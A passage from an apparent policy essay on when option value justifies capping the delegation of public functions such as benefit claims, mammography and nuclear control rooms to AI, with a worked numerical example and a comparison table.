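Even if only delegation is irreversible, the prospect of better information doesn't always justify delegating less now. The original option-value result holds when the choice is all-or-nothing or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount delegated. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that in more general cases, the prospect of better information can increase or decrease early commitment, depending on the shape of the payoffs.

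For example, suppose an office can permanently hand over its housing claims to an AI system now for a total gain of 10, and can hand over its disability claims next year for a gain of 12. There is an even chance that the system has a flaw that will stop it for months. If people still decide one kind of claim, they can cover the other and the flaw causes no loss, but if the office has handed over both kinds, the flaw causes a loss of 30.

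Suppose first that the office won't learn about the flaw before next year's decision. Handing over only the housing claims gains 10, handing over only the disability claims gains 12, and handing over both gains 22 − 15 = 7 on average. The office should therefore keep the housing claims with people now and hand over the disability claims next year.

Now suppose that the office will find out by next year whether the flaw exists. It can hand over the housing claims at once and add the disability claims only if there is no flaw. This gains 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 on average, compared with 12 if it holds back the housing claims. The prospect of better information makes it sensible to hand over the housing claims earlier, because the office can respond to a flaw by keeping the disability claims in human hands.

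*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution still holds more widely than economists generally recognise. It holds whenever information is worth more to a decision-maker who has stayed flexible. The office above doesn't meet this condition, because information about the flaw is worth 6 if it has already handed over the housing claims and nothing if it hasn't. The case for caution also fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

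A regulator would therefore need to consider how else the institution could respond to a fault. If an office could borrow officers from another service when one service failed, it might safely delegate the first service earlier. If every service used the same AI model and had dismissed its officers, the office could not respond this way, and the usual argument for delaying delegation would apply again.

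### Functions that plausibly meet all five premises

The table gives a rough judgement for five functions, based on the evidence about skills, outages and trials in each field.

| Function | Harm uncertain? | Hard to undo? | Does limited use or waiting inform? | Would somebody act? | Is delay affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding difficult benefit claims | Yes | Yes, once few officers remain | Yes, through appeals and random samples | Yes, if an outside body controls the cap | Usually, if urgent claims are quick |
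| Reading mammograms | Yes, before trials | Yes, if hospitals stop training radiologists | Yes, through trials | Probably | Less so once trials favour AI |
| Driving taxis | Yes, for new companies | Not for driving skill, but possibly for the taxi trade | Yes, for common faults | Yes, through permits | Not where the cars are clearly safer |
| Running a nuclear control room | Yes | Yes | Poorly, because serious failures are rare | Yes | Yes |
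| Carrying out government policy without officials | Yes | Yes | Poorly, if the harm needs wide use | Doubtful | Unclear |

Difficult benefit claims fit the premises of the option-value argument best, and asylum or child protection cases may fit them too. The work takes years to learn, appeals or second opinions in a small share of cases reveal some mistakes, and somebody outside the office can decide whether to extend delegation. Child protection fits less well because a wrong decision to leave a child at home may never lead to an appeal. An agency would have to follow up a random sample of families before it could claim to be learning from these decisions.

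For such functions, option value justifies a temporary cap, set below the point at which the institution can no longer return to human decisions. The regulator should raise the cap when good evidence supports doing so, and remove it if the remaining risk no longer justifies its drawbacks. If the institution collects no evidence while the cap is in place, it bears those drawbacks without learning whether it could safely delegate more.

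The argument is weaker for routine claims that depend only on age and income, because an office can thoroughly test the AI on them in a few months and recover quickly from errors. Trainees still need some of these claims to learn on. Heydari argues more generally that human involvement can prepare for greater delegation later, because people who do the work and review the AI's answers become better supervisors and supply corrections that improve the system.

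A few more years without incident in a nuclear control room provide little evidence about a failure that might happen once in a thousand years. The reason for keeping operators is that they may be needed at any time, and that reason would remain even if nobody expected to learn anything from those years.

The option-value argument is weakest when a government replaces officials with AI. If a ministry uses AI to carry out policies that its own staff would have resisted, the people who learn of the bad results may be the ones who wanted them. Being able to reverse the delegation gives little protection then, because the argument assumes that the decision-maker is willing to change course. A legislature that wants officials to keep making those decisions needs a reason that doesn't depend on learning from results, such as the affected person's right to a hearing.
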